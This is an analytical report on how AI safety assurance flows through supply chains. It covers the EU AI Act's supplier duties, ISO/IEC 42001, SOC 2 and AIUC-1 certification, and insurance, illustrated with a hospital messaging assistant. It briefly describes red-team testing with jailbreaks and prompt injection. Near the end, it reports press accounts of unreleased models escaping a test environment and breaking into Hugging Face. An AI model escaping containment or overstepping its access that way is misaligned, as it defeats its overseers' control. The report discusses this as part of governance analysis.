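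So far the section binds only the department, not its suppliers. Congress set no deadline for the framework, though it required a progress report by 16 June 2026. Less than a month after that date, the department suspended the outside assessments that would have given an AI version of CMMC most of its force. During the pause, buyers can ask only for the two kinds of self-assessment, which test general information security and have no AI-specific requirements. The department must also weigh any new security rules against the effects of slowing AI development, and it suspended outside certification partly to speed up its purchasing. Crowell & Moring points out that CMMC began with a clause in the fiscal 2020 act and took years to reach contracts.

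Even a complete framework would cover only security, which is one part of safety. It could make it harder for an attacker to steal a model, corrupt its training data or read patients' messages. But if a military hospital bought the messaging assistant, the integrator, developer and host could meet every security requirement while the software still classified chest pain as a routine query.

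## Supplier duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers more aspects of safety than the American defence rules, since its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, accuracy and record-keeping as well as cybersecurity. But it imposes fewer duties on firms further up the supply chain. CMMC sets a level for every firm that handles protected information, whatever its tier, whereas the AI Act makes one firm, the *provider*, responsible for the finished system and leaves it to get what it needs from its suppliers.

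The Act entered into force in August 2024. In July 2026 the EU amended it with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which rewrote parts of the article on suppliers and postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

### Which firm is the provider

According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because it serves a sensitive purpose such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing (Annex III). Annex III also lists emergency triage of patients, so the hospital's messaging assistant could qualify under either annex.

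Under the amended Article 6, AI used solely for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A tool that only books appointments would probably not count as one, but an assistant that could misfile a message about chest pain is much harder to exclude.

The provider makes the first judgement about whether its system is high-risk. Even for a use on the Annex III list, a provider that finds no significant risk of harm can set the high-risk rules aside if it documents its assessment and registers the system. The recitals of the Omnibus (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) keep the registration requirement but simplify it.

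If the integrator accepts that its assistant is high-risk, it is the provider because it developed and sells the assistant, even though it trained no model. *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, adds that a provider can be based outside the EU and that the Act covers high-risk systems even if they are open source.

The hospital is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, and has lighter duties, but it can become a provider by accident. Under paragraph 1 of *Article 25*, published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, anyone takes on all the provider's duties if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that bought a general office chatbot and set it to sort patients' messages would probably become a provider by changing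 the chatbot's purpose.

The chatbot's maker would then have to give the hospital technical documentation, a list of known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the standard terms may be enough, and a cautious maker has good reason to include one.

### What the provider has to do

Article 17 requires the integrator to run a documented quality-management system. Its 13 elements include a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for designing and testing the AI system, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents, and an accountability framework. Suppliers barely appear in the list, except in an item on resources that mentions security of supply.

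A provider's effort on its quality management system should be proportionate to its size, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official amendments. Some small firms may simplify parts of that system, but every provider must keep the rigour its product needs to comply.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the Act sets no numerical limit on how many urgent messages the assistant may miss. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Unlike the standard, the Act allows a public authority to disagree with the level the integrator chose.

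The integrator can measure missed messages with its own test questions and logs, but it needs the developer's help to document the data used to build the model or find out why errors doubled overnight. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) reviews the high-risk requirements and finds that providers may need information from suppliers for risk management, data governance, accuracy, record-keeping, monitoring and incident reports.

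### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) is the Act's main tool for obtaining that help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system to make a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

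The July amendment added "AI model". MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported in the spring that parliamentary officials wanted the cooperation duties to reach providers of general-purpose models. Schnurr had already read "components" as including models, so the addition mostly removes the argument, which a developer's lawyers might have made, that it does not.

In the hospital example, the integrator needs one agreement with the developer and another with the host. The developer might agree to warn the integrator before it replaces the model, to disclose known weaknesses on medical questions, and to help investigate a missed emergency. The host might agree to keep access logs and report outages. These terms are guesses, because the article doesn't list any. It requires only that the assistance reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art.

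Schnurr sees some merit in this vagueness, since firms can fit the terms to the product. But a supplier that cannot tell how much it will have to disclose may refuse to sell for high-risk uses, and medicine is one of the areas where refusals would do the most harm. This prediction comes from a project that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported, and all three could be suppliers themselves. Still, the exemption for makers who rule out high-risk uses suggests that lawmakers expected some refusals.

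The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, may publish free model contract terms. These would save small integrators some legal fees, but they would be voluntary, so a large developer could refuse to sign them.

An integrator that buys its model through a cloud host depends on the host to pass questions up to the developer and answers back down, and some of the detail will probably get lost. In tests, Hopkins and colleagues found that explanations of an AI system's output became less faithful as such chains grew longer and wider.

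An assistant may also consult an online search service about a medicine as it works. The search company has then supplied a service to a high-risk system, possibly without knowing it. Schnurr doubts that the integrator could get a written agreement from the search company, and leaves open whether the article should apply to such companies.

### The open-source exception

The duty to make an agreement does not apply to third parties who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. For example, a volunteer who maintains a free and open-source program for splitting text into sentences does not need an agreement with the integrator. Search services are usually not exempt, because most are free to use but not open source.

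The exception does not cover general-purpose models, so a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download still falls under Article 25. It is unclear how this would work in practice, since the developer may never learn who has downloaded the model and the integrator has nobody to negotiate with. A small integrator that chooses a free model to save money could be legally required to sign an agreement with a company that does not respond to it.

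### What the developer owes under Article 53

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which apply whether or not anyone builds a high-risk system on the model. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report in Arabic, summarises the Commission's guidance. The developer has to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training content, and tell firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits.

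Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum information that the supplier of a general-purpose AI model must give integrators, including the tasks the model is meant for, its input and output formats, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. This general information would not show how often the model mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, so the integrator would still have to test for that.

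Developers of open-source models can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless their model poses *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them against attack, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents to the authorities, not to integrators.

Some integrators may have to produce such documents themselves. Schnurr notes that a customer who fine-tunes a general-purpose model (trains it further on its own data) may become the provider of the new version. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, therefore treats fine-tuners as a separate kind of firm from integrators.

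The table shows the main handovers if the hospital's assistant is high-risk.

| From | To | What | Article | Compulsory from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Integrator | Documentation on the model's capabilities and limits | 53 | August 2025 |
| Developer | Integrator | Information, technical access and help, under a written agreement | 25 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Host | Integrator | The same, for its hosting service | 25 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
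| Integrator | Hospital | Instructions for use, including accuracy and known risks | 13 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Hospital | Integrator | Reports of risks and serious incidents | 26 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The developer and the host have no direct duties to the hospital under these articles. But the instructions the hospital receives should include the assistant's tested accuracy, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not.

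### Most providers assess themselves

Before selling the assistant, the integrator must establish that it meets the Act's requirements, a step called *conformity assessment*. For some systems, a government-designated outside assessor, called a *notified body*, must take part. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require one. Under Article 43, providers of the other systems may check their own work and sign a declaration, which is a form of self-attestation overseen by a regulator.

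Annex I systems follow the assessment procedure for the product they belong to. If the assistant were a medical device in a class that requires a notified body, the integrator would have to use one. The Omnibus clarifies that adding AI to a product does not by itself trigger this requirement. Where product law lets a manufacturer opt out of outside assessment, the manufacturer can do so only by applying recognised standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems.

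No article of the Act requires a developer or host to hold a certificate. A developer could offer its integrators an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the written agreement is supposed to give the integrator what it needs to comply. A certificate with no information about how the model fails would do little to meet that need. The Act instead requires suppliers to provide information and assistance, and this duty mostly extends only one step up the supply chain. Article 25 does not require the developer to make a similar agreement with the company that labels its data.

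### How a harmonised standard works

The Act's requirements are broad, so the EU relies on *harmonised standards* to fill in the detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them. According to its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

A provider that follows the standard then benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, and it does not need a certificate to do so. Authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission stresses in its request to the standards bodies that the presumption extends only to those requirements. The standard is voluntary, and a provider can comply by other means if it can prove that they work. The code of practice for general-purpose models,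 which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives no such presumption.

This arrangement gives the people who write standards considerable influence over what the law means in practice. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are written.

### The European quality-management standard

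EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the Act, sets out a quality-management system for providers of AI systems. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology rules. The Commission has since recognised it, with effect from 14 October. Providers that implement it are presumed to comply with Article 17, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox.

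EN 18286 overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but neither can replace the other. The European standard follows the structure of Article 17 and is mainly for providers of high-risk systems. BSI (2026), a British certifier, compared Article 17 with existing standards and found that neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 matched the article's requirement for a strategy on legal compliance and conformity assessment. An integrator with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would already have done some of the paperwork but would have no presumption of conformity.

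The presumption of conformity from EN 18286 doesn't cover the assistant's accuracy, data or risk management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader suite. An integrator could follow EN 18286 and still break the law by selling an assistant that misses too many emergencies.

### The postponed dates

Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The stated reasons were that the standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late.

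The delay covers Articles 17 and 25 as well as the technical requirements. Article 53 kept its timetable, so its duties apply from August 2025 and the Commission can enforce them, including with fines, from August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have a transitional period. Arab48 reports that the Commission has been reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, although its requests for information do not imply that any of them broke the rules.

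Older high-risk systems get a further concession. If the integrator lawfully sells one copy of the assistant before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly, at which point all the duties apply. This encourages the integrator to launch early and then change as little as possible, which is a bad incentive for software that needs regular correction. The recitals don't settle whether the assistant's design would count as changed if a developer replaced the underlying model.

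Suppliers of Annex I products may also end up with lighter duties. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to limit the AI Act's requirements, and Articles 17 and 25 are among those that could be limited. If the assistant were a medical device, its integrator might never have to meet all of the Act's requirements.

### Has the delay weakened buyers' demands?

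A hospital that expected its supplier to be breaking the law from August 2026 had a strong reason to insist on evidence of compliance. Now that the deadline has been postponed by sixteen months, the hospital has less reason to drop a supplier that offers none. The delay lowers q in the inequality qV > C, so some suppliers for which qV only slightly exceeded C will put off the expense.

The delay probably has little effect on certificates, because the Act never required buyers to ask for them. Microsoft, for example, dropped its ISO/IEC 42001 requirement before the EU adopted the delay. A three-year contract signed in December 2026 will still be running when both postponed dates have passed, so a careful hospital would ask now how the integrator plans to comply.

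The written agreements with suppliers are more vulnerable. Until the new dates, an integrator that asks its host for a written agreement can't cite a legal duty that binds them both. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a pause, but its contributors include lawyers who advise on compliance. Only a minority of American prime contractors relaxed their demands after the defence department's pause, but those demands were already in place, while many European buyers had yet to make any. Comparing tenders from before and after July 2026 would give better evidence than either the warning or the American example.

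### Do private certificates fill the gap?

Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy institute, argues that companies are turning to ISO/IEC 42001 because governments have not supplied clear rules, and that "the market is already deciding what counts as safe". Bologa's evidence is a list of large technology companies that hold certificates and a comment from Synthesia, an AI video company, that standards give it structure.

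Buyers can ask for certificates in the meantime. But Microsoft was already asking suppliers for ISO/IEC 42001 certification before the Commission proposed the delay, so the postponement can't explain all the demand. A certificate also doesn't replace the postponed rules, which would oblige the integrator to show that this particular assistant is accurate enough, tell the hospital how accurate it is, and monitor it after the sale. Bologa accepts that a certificate does not guarantee accurate answers.

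A hospital could write the delayed duties into its contract, starting with the accuracy figures and a requirement that the integrator make Article 25 agreements early. The integrator could also adopt EN 18286 before it has to. Bologa expects companies to use both standards, ISO's for customers around the world and the European one for the law, and thinks small vendors may struggle with the cost. The integrator with 40 staff, which could barely justify one certificate, would then maintain two overlapping systems. It would still have no right under Article 25 to its host's help until December 2027 at the earliest.

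## AI integrators and agent vendors

While the EU's high-risk duties are on hold, demand for AI safety reaches integrators mostly through their customers. Firms that sell AI products to larger companies probably face more of this demand than anyone else in the supply chain, although the best-known statistic on it overstates how firm it is.

A-LIGN (2026), an audit firm that sells certification, reported in January that 80% of companies that use AI were already getting questions from customers about how they manage its risks. A third of the organisations had no strategy for AI compliance. A market research company ran the survey for A-LIGN in August and September 2025, with 1,043 respondents, 85% of them from companies headquartered in the United States. Nearly all the organisations went through at least two audits a year, and 60% of respondents worked with the US government, so the sample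 leaned towards firms whose customers regularly ask for evidence.

Orloff, a security executive who advises A-LIGN, cites the same survey in *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* for the broader claim that four in five organisations get such questions. This omits the restriction to companies that use AI. A vendor could have answered yes to the survey after one polite enquiry all year, whereas q, the chance that a buyer drops a supplier without a certificate, depends on the number of sales lost.

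Orloff's own account suggests that q is still low. Some vendors tell prospective customers that ISO/IEC 42001 is "on our roadmap", and for now the customers accept that answer. Orloff would not accept it two years in a row, and expects the certificate to become a basic condition of doing business within two years. Orloff has a stake in that forecast, which relied partly on the AI Act's high-risk duties starting in 2026. The EU has since postponed those duties.

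Orloff also suggests that any vendor can count the deals in the past two quarters in which a customer raised AI, and see how many it won. Suppose the 40-person integrator finds twelve such deals and lost two of them because it had no certificate. Its estimate of q is about 17%, well below the 30% at which certifying would pay off in the earlier example. Twelve deals is a tiny sample, but it is better evidence about this firm than a national survey.

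In ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026), 55% of respondents said in September that their firm had stepped up its checks on AI vendors, compared with 43% the year before. The 261 respondents worked at financial firms, and all were either clients of ACA, a compliance consultancy, or members of a professional society for compliance staff. Stepped-up checks could mean anything from two more lines in a questionnaire to a refusal to buy. Many of the vendors are also very large, since 85% of the firms used enterprise or private versions of tools such as ChatGPT and Claude.

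ACA also found that only 38% of the firms had a formal programme for testing what their AI tools produce. Most of the rest are poorly placed to check a vendor's accuracy claims, which may explain why outside evidence appeals to these buyers.

### How many firms hold ISO/IEC 42001

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of ISO 42001 adoption. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026) reports finding no verified adoption rate in a search of ISO, IEC, American and EU sources and major news outlets. Bright Defense helps firms prepare for certification, so it would have had good reason to publish a high rate if it had found one.

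Published figures for the number of certified organisations come from companies announcing their own certificates. Boston Consulting Group said in January 2026 that it was among the first 100 organisations in the world to be certified. In October, Aventra Group's *Among the Giants* (2026) put the Malaysian technology company among "fewer than 400" holders worldwide and a single-digit number in Malaysia. Taken at face value, these claims suggest a few hundred certificates, compared with the 1.1 million organisations that held ISO 9001 in 2012. But Aventra gave no source, and a company announcing a certificate has a reason to make the group of holders sound small.

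In June 2026 BSI (2026), the British certifier, announced that NUWAVE, a telephone-services company, was the first US-based firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001, although Amazon's cloud business had announced its certificate 19 months earlier and the AI developer Anthropic 17 months earlier. Perhaps BSI meant the first American firm among its own clients.

Adding up the certificates in the registers of accredited certifiers would give a better figure, although it would miss those from unaccredited certifiers. The registers are new, since ANAB, the American accreditation body, approved its first certifier for the standard in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. UKAS, the British equivalent, gave its first approval in January 2026, according to Bright Defense.

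The best-known certificate holders are mostly American firms that sell software, cloud services or advice, such as Snowflake, Salesforce and ServiceNow. They may be better known because they could get an accredited certificate earlier than most and they publicise it in English, so their prominence does not establish that American software firms dominate. Holders elsewhere include Suprema, a South Korean maker of fingerprint and face readers for doors. Its certificate covers the AI in three named product lines, so a buyer can tell whether the AI in a particular reader is covered.

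Certificate holders tend to cite customers as their reason for getting certified. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Suprema's chief executive, Hanchul Kim, said customers need to know that someone independent has verified how the company governs its AI. Aventra claims that its clients can now skip vendor reviews that used to take months. But a certificate for management processes is not a good reason to stop reviewing the software.

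These statements are marketing, and companies may give different answers in other settings. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* summarises 861 responses, mostly from small and European organisations, about standards of every kind. Quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting a standard, followed by regulation and supplier requirements. Firms that adopted ISO 9001 usually named their customers first, so either motives vary by standard or respondents prefer to report the more admirable ones. Nobody appears to have asked a proper sample of ISO/IEC 42001 holders why they adopted it.

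### Three documents, three subjects

If the hospital asks its integrator for proof that the messaging assistant is safe, the integrator could offer a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or a newer certificate called AIUC-1. Each covers something different.

The current SOC 2 criteria have no section specific to AI. An accountant can confirm that the integrator limits which staff read patients' messages without checking whether a cleverly worded message can make the assistant reveal another patient's details. Some firms add AI controls to an existing SOC 2 examination, as A-LIGN's *The State of Compliance 2026* notes, while others pursue ISO/IEC 42001 instead. A buyer therefore has to read the SOC 2 report to find out whether the accountant examined the AI.

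AICPA, the accountants' institute that owns the SOC 2 criteria, proposed changes to them in October. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the draft would add points of focus on topics such as AI governance, model monitoring, training data handling, prompt manipulation and data poisoning. Points of focus are only examples, so auditors could still give two integrators clean reports after examining their AI with very different levels of scrutiny.

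The institute is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The new criteria would apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though firms could adopt them sooner. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that in November the institute proposed a second set of changes, to the criteria for how a firm describes its own system. The hospital would look in that description to find out which company's model the assistant uses.

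ISO/IEC 42001 deals only with AI but sets no test for the product. Orloff recommends the certificate but concedes that it will not detect a software vendor that quietly swaps its language model for a cheaper one. The standard may also give engineers little practical help. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build software on other organisations' models and surveyed 86. Most understood the risks well but often did too little about them when choosing a model, and their main complaint was a lack of concrete guidance. The paper describes frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 as too high-level for everyday development work.

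AIUC-1 tests the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI *agents*, which are systems that use a model to take actions such as looking up a record or changing a booking. Most people would call the hospital's assistant an agent if it could move a patient's appointment without asking staff.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
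| What it covers | A service firm's controls | The firm's management of AI | A particular AI agent |
| Who examines | An accountant | A certification body | AIUC tests; an audit firm gathers evidence |
| Who approves the examiners | Licensing authorities for accountants | Accreditation bodies such as ANAB | AIUC |
| How often | Usually yearly | Yearly, in a three-year cycle | Yearly audit, with tests at least every quarter |
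| Could it reveal that the assistant misfiles chest pain? | Very unlikely | Only if the integrator's own process measures it | Yes, if the tests include such messages |

### What AIUC-1 tests

According to Cabahu's *AIUC-1 Support*, a consultancy's sales listing, AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones. They fall under six headings: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Some controls are technical and others are legal or organisational.

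The vendor chooses an agent to certify, then gathers evidence about its controls and fixes the gaps. AIUC tests the agent with simulations modelled on real failures, including jailbreaks, attempts to extract private data, and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. The vendor fixes the problems the tests expose. An audit firm checks the evidence and writes a report, and AIUC issues the certificate. The vendor also gets a badge for its website and sales material, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells a customer-service agent.

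TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, an Italian news report, explains that AI systems run the test simulations and analyse the results, and that people make the final check. The number of tests varies widely. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, faced more than 5,000, and the accounting firm KPMG faced more than 900 for a single tool, aIQ Capture. CFO Dive reports that KPMG's tests found no critical or major weakness.

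Passing many tests is weaker evidence for a buyer than it seems, because the tests are spread over many risks. Suppose 100 of them concerned medical messages and the assistant handled all 100 correctly. An assistant that gets 3% of such messages wrong would still have about a 5% chance of doing that (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), and at 500 medical messages a day it would make about 15 mistakes daily. Simulated attacks are also a poor sample of what patients write, so the hospital would need tests on messages like those its patients send. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* notes that vendors receive pass and fail rates for each category of risk, and these rates would be far more useful to the hospital than the badge.

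The quarterly retests suit software whose underlying model can change between audits. If the developer replaced the model the day after a retest, the next one should catch any new fault within about three months. The annual certificate will not reflect those results, so *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Zeltser, advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results. It also recommends checking which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered.

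### Backers and critics

AIUC's founders are Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of the AI safety research organisation METR. TecnoAndroid puts the company's total funding at about €47 million. AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It also consulted a group of corporate security chiefs that grew from about 60 to 250 members in 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance now lists certified firms in its public registry.

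Besides ElevenLabs and KPMG, the certified companies include Cursor and Lovable, which make AI coding tools, and the automation company UiPath. IT Brief reports that UiPath also gave technical advice on the standard. UiPath may have passed because it already knew the subject well, an advantage a newcomer would not have.

In October, AICPA and AIUC announced a combined review of AI systems and agents, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. Journal of Accountancy reports that the review is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027. It would fill much of the gap in SOC 2 sooner than the revised criteria would, at least for vendors that choose to buy it.

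Zeltser's main objection is that AIUC not only writes the standard but also approves the audit firms, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the firms that pass. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at each step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too high. AIUC also doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. Paperwork alone can satisfy some of the safety and societal controls.

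AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. The strength of that reason depends on who pays the claims. AIUC says in *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) that "leading insurers" offer the cover. If those insurers carry most of the risk, a bad certificate would damage AIUC's reputation with them, but AIUC would lose little money in claims. The insurers would then have the strongest financial interest in whether the tests work, and they could act on it by refusing to rely on the tests.

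### When an insurer does the asking

The ElevenLabs insurance policy, announced in February 2026, was the first based on an AIUC-1 certificate. It covers the actions of voice agents working for the company's customers, such as giving a caller wrong information. The insurers can use the test results to judge the risk.

An insurer could start a cascade of certification requirements even if no buyer were interested in AI standards. The hospital's own insurer might refuse to cover harm from an AI assistant unless its vendor held a particular certificate. The hospital would then put that certificate in its tender, much as Microsoft demands card-security evidence because the card industry requires it. Alternatively, the integrator's insurer could demand the certificate, and the hospital would need to ask only whether the integrator had insurance, which hospitals already know how to do.

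Insurance adds a term to the inequality for the supplier's choice. If D is the yearly saving on premiums from holding a certificate, certifying pays when:

qV + D > C

If the certificate costs the small integrator $18,000 a year and q is 20%, the integrator expects to lose $12,000 of its $60,000 margin each year by refusing to certify, so it won't certify. Saving more than $6,000 a year on insurance would make certification worthwhile, even if customers were no more insistent. The saving counts only if the integrator would have bought insurance anyway.

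Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, a consultant's commentary, expects insurance to discipline vendors faster than governance frameworks can, and writes that "An uninsurable agent is an undeployable one." That is a forecast at best, since ElevenLabs' platform was already running more than three million voice agents when the company announced the first policy. Neely's practical advice, to ask who insures the vendor and what the policy excludes, is better. For the hospital, a policy that pays for a wrong opening time but excludes injury would be almost worthless.

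Insurers also usually set premiums using years of past claims, and AI agents have hardly any. Thousands of agents depend on a few developers' models, so a single faulty model update could produce claims from many policyholders in the same week. Insurers dislike this kind of risk because they count on most customers not claiming at once. Some may respond by excluding AI altogether, in which case a certificate would not help a vendor get cover from them.

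Even if insurers get integrators to certify their agents, the requirement might not spread to model developers. AIUC tests the finished agent with the developer's model inside it, so an insurer that trusts the result has less need for a certificate from the developer. An insurer with hundreds of policies on agents that share one model might still want to know more about that model, and would have more influence over its developer than a 40-person integrator has.

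### The burden on small vendors

Many buyers and advisers want more than one certificate or report. Zeltser suggests checking that a vendor with AIUC-1 also holds ISO/IEC 42001, because AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management behind it. Schellman (2026), which audits against both standards, says leading AI companies are adopting both, and KPMG and UiPath have done so. Many buyers will also expect a SOC 2 report.

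To illustrate the effect on a small firm, assume each of the three costs as much as the earlier estimate for ISO/IEC 42001. Actual prices for AIUC-1 and SOC 2 will differ.

| | Small integrator (40 staff) | Large integrator (3,000 staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of three documents | $54,000 | $285,000 |
| Cost per employee | $1,350 | $95 |
| Yearly margin at stake | $60,000 | $2 million |
| Lowest q at which all three pay | 90% | about 14% |

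The small integrator would pay for all three only if it were almost sure that its customers would otherwise leave. In reality the documents overlap, although Orloff says that firms with SOC 2 and ISO 27001 must still write the AI-specific policies for ISO/IEC 42001 from scratch. The overlap helps established vendors most, because they already have certificates to build on.

Certification also takes staff time. Bright Defense expects the work for ISO/IEC 42001 to take months and to involve engineers, lawyers, security staff and purchasing. At a 40-person company, the same four or five people may fill all these roles, and they would otherwise be testing the assistant. In A-LIGN's survey, one in four organisations named managing several audits a year as their greatest compliance problem, and one in five named a shortage of staff.

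Certification may favour large firms for reasons besides price. A hospital may overlook a missing certificate if it has heard of the vendor, but leave an unknown vendor without one off its shortlist.

But the young car-parts makers' readiness to get ISO 14001 suggests that unknown vendors also gain the most from a certificate. A certificate can also replace customers' own reviews of a vendor, which are a greater burden for a firm with one security employee than for a firm with fifty. Without certificates, cautious buyers might choose the largest vendor.

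Several holders of AIUC-1 are young companies, which gives this reply some support, but they are also well funded. ElevenLabs, founded in 2022, was valued at $11 billion when it got its policy, and Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, lists Goldman Sachs's investment arm and Thomson Reuters among its investors. Their success therefore reveals little about what the hospital's integrator could afford. Better evidence would come from comparing the tenders that small vendors entered before and after they got a certificate with those of similar vendors that never applied.

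## Cloud hosts and model developers

Small vendors may struggle to afford one certificate, but the largest companies above them in the supply chain already have theirs. AWS, Google Cloud, Anthropic and Microsoft all announced ISO/IEC 42001 certificates within sixteen months of the standard's publication. An integrator can therefore meet a hospital's demand for a certificate at once, without anything changing, by passing on one its host already had. Customers have a harder time getting what a host or developer would not have supplied anyway, such as a certificate with a wider scope, test results on medical messages, or notice before a model changes.

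### What the certificates cover

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was the first major host to announce a certificate, in November 2024. A year later it completed its first surveillance audit with no findings (Patil, *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*). Manfra (2024) announced Google Cloud's certificate in December 2024, and Anthropic (2025) announced its own in January 2025. Microsoft's first certificate covered Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*). Microsoft (2025) later added a certificate for its catalogue of models. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page describes the scope of its certificate but gives no date or auditor.

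| Firm | What the certificate covers | Announced | Auditor and accreditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | November 2024 | Schellman, ANAB |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | December 2024 | – |
| Anthropic | Its "AI management system" | January 2025 | Schellman, ANAB |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, with Copilot Studio added in 2026 | March 2025 | Mastermind, IAS |
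| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | July 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, as AI producer and provider | – | – |

Of the four AWS services, the hospital's integrator would probably use Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. The certificate covers AWS's management of Bedrock, but not how other companies trained the models offered there.

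Certification can also cover a named service but exclude part of it. AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* page, which covers the company's other ISO certificates, includes Bedrock but excludes Bedrock Marketplace, which offers a wider choice of models. An integrator that chose its model from the Marketplace could truthfully tell the hospital that it used Bedrock, and the hospital could easily assume that the security certificate applied.

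Google's scope looks the widest because it covers the whole cloud platform, but Google defines it by the products customers use and does not mention Google DeepMind, the laboratory that trains the Gemini models. Google Cloud also acknowledges on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Anthropic's announcement lists no products, so a buyer has to open the certificate on the company's website to see what the auditors examined.

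OpenAI describes its scope by role, which is more informative. It lists the roles of AI producer, which develops AI, and AI provider, which supplies it, so at least some model development should be in scope. It does not list the role of AI customer, which would cover its own staff's use of AI. The product table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has columns for SOC 2 and for ISO's security and privacy standards, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer can therefore check whether the coding assistant Codex is in scope for security, but has to rely on the phrase "business AI products" for AI management.

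The most important ambiguity in these scopes is whether they cover unreleased models. In July 2026, according to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model in internal testing may or may not count as one of OpenAI's "consumer and business" models. Even if it does, an auditor who samples a management system once a year may never look at that test.

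AI that a company uses internally is also hard to classify. Microsoft's engineers use AI agents to help assess Copilot's risks, with people making the final decisions, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Those agents are not among the three certified systems, although the auditor may well have come across them while examining how Microsoft reviews its products.

### Many small buyers, few suppliers

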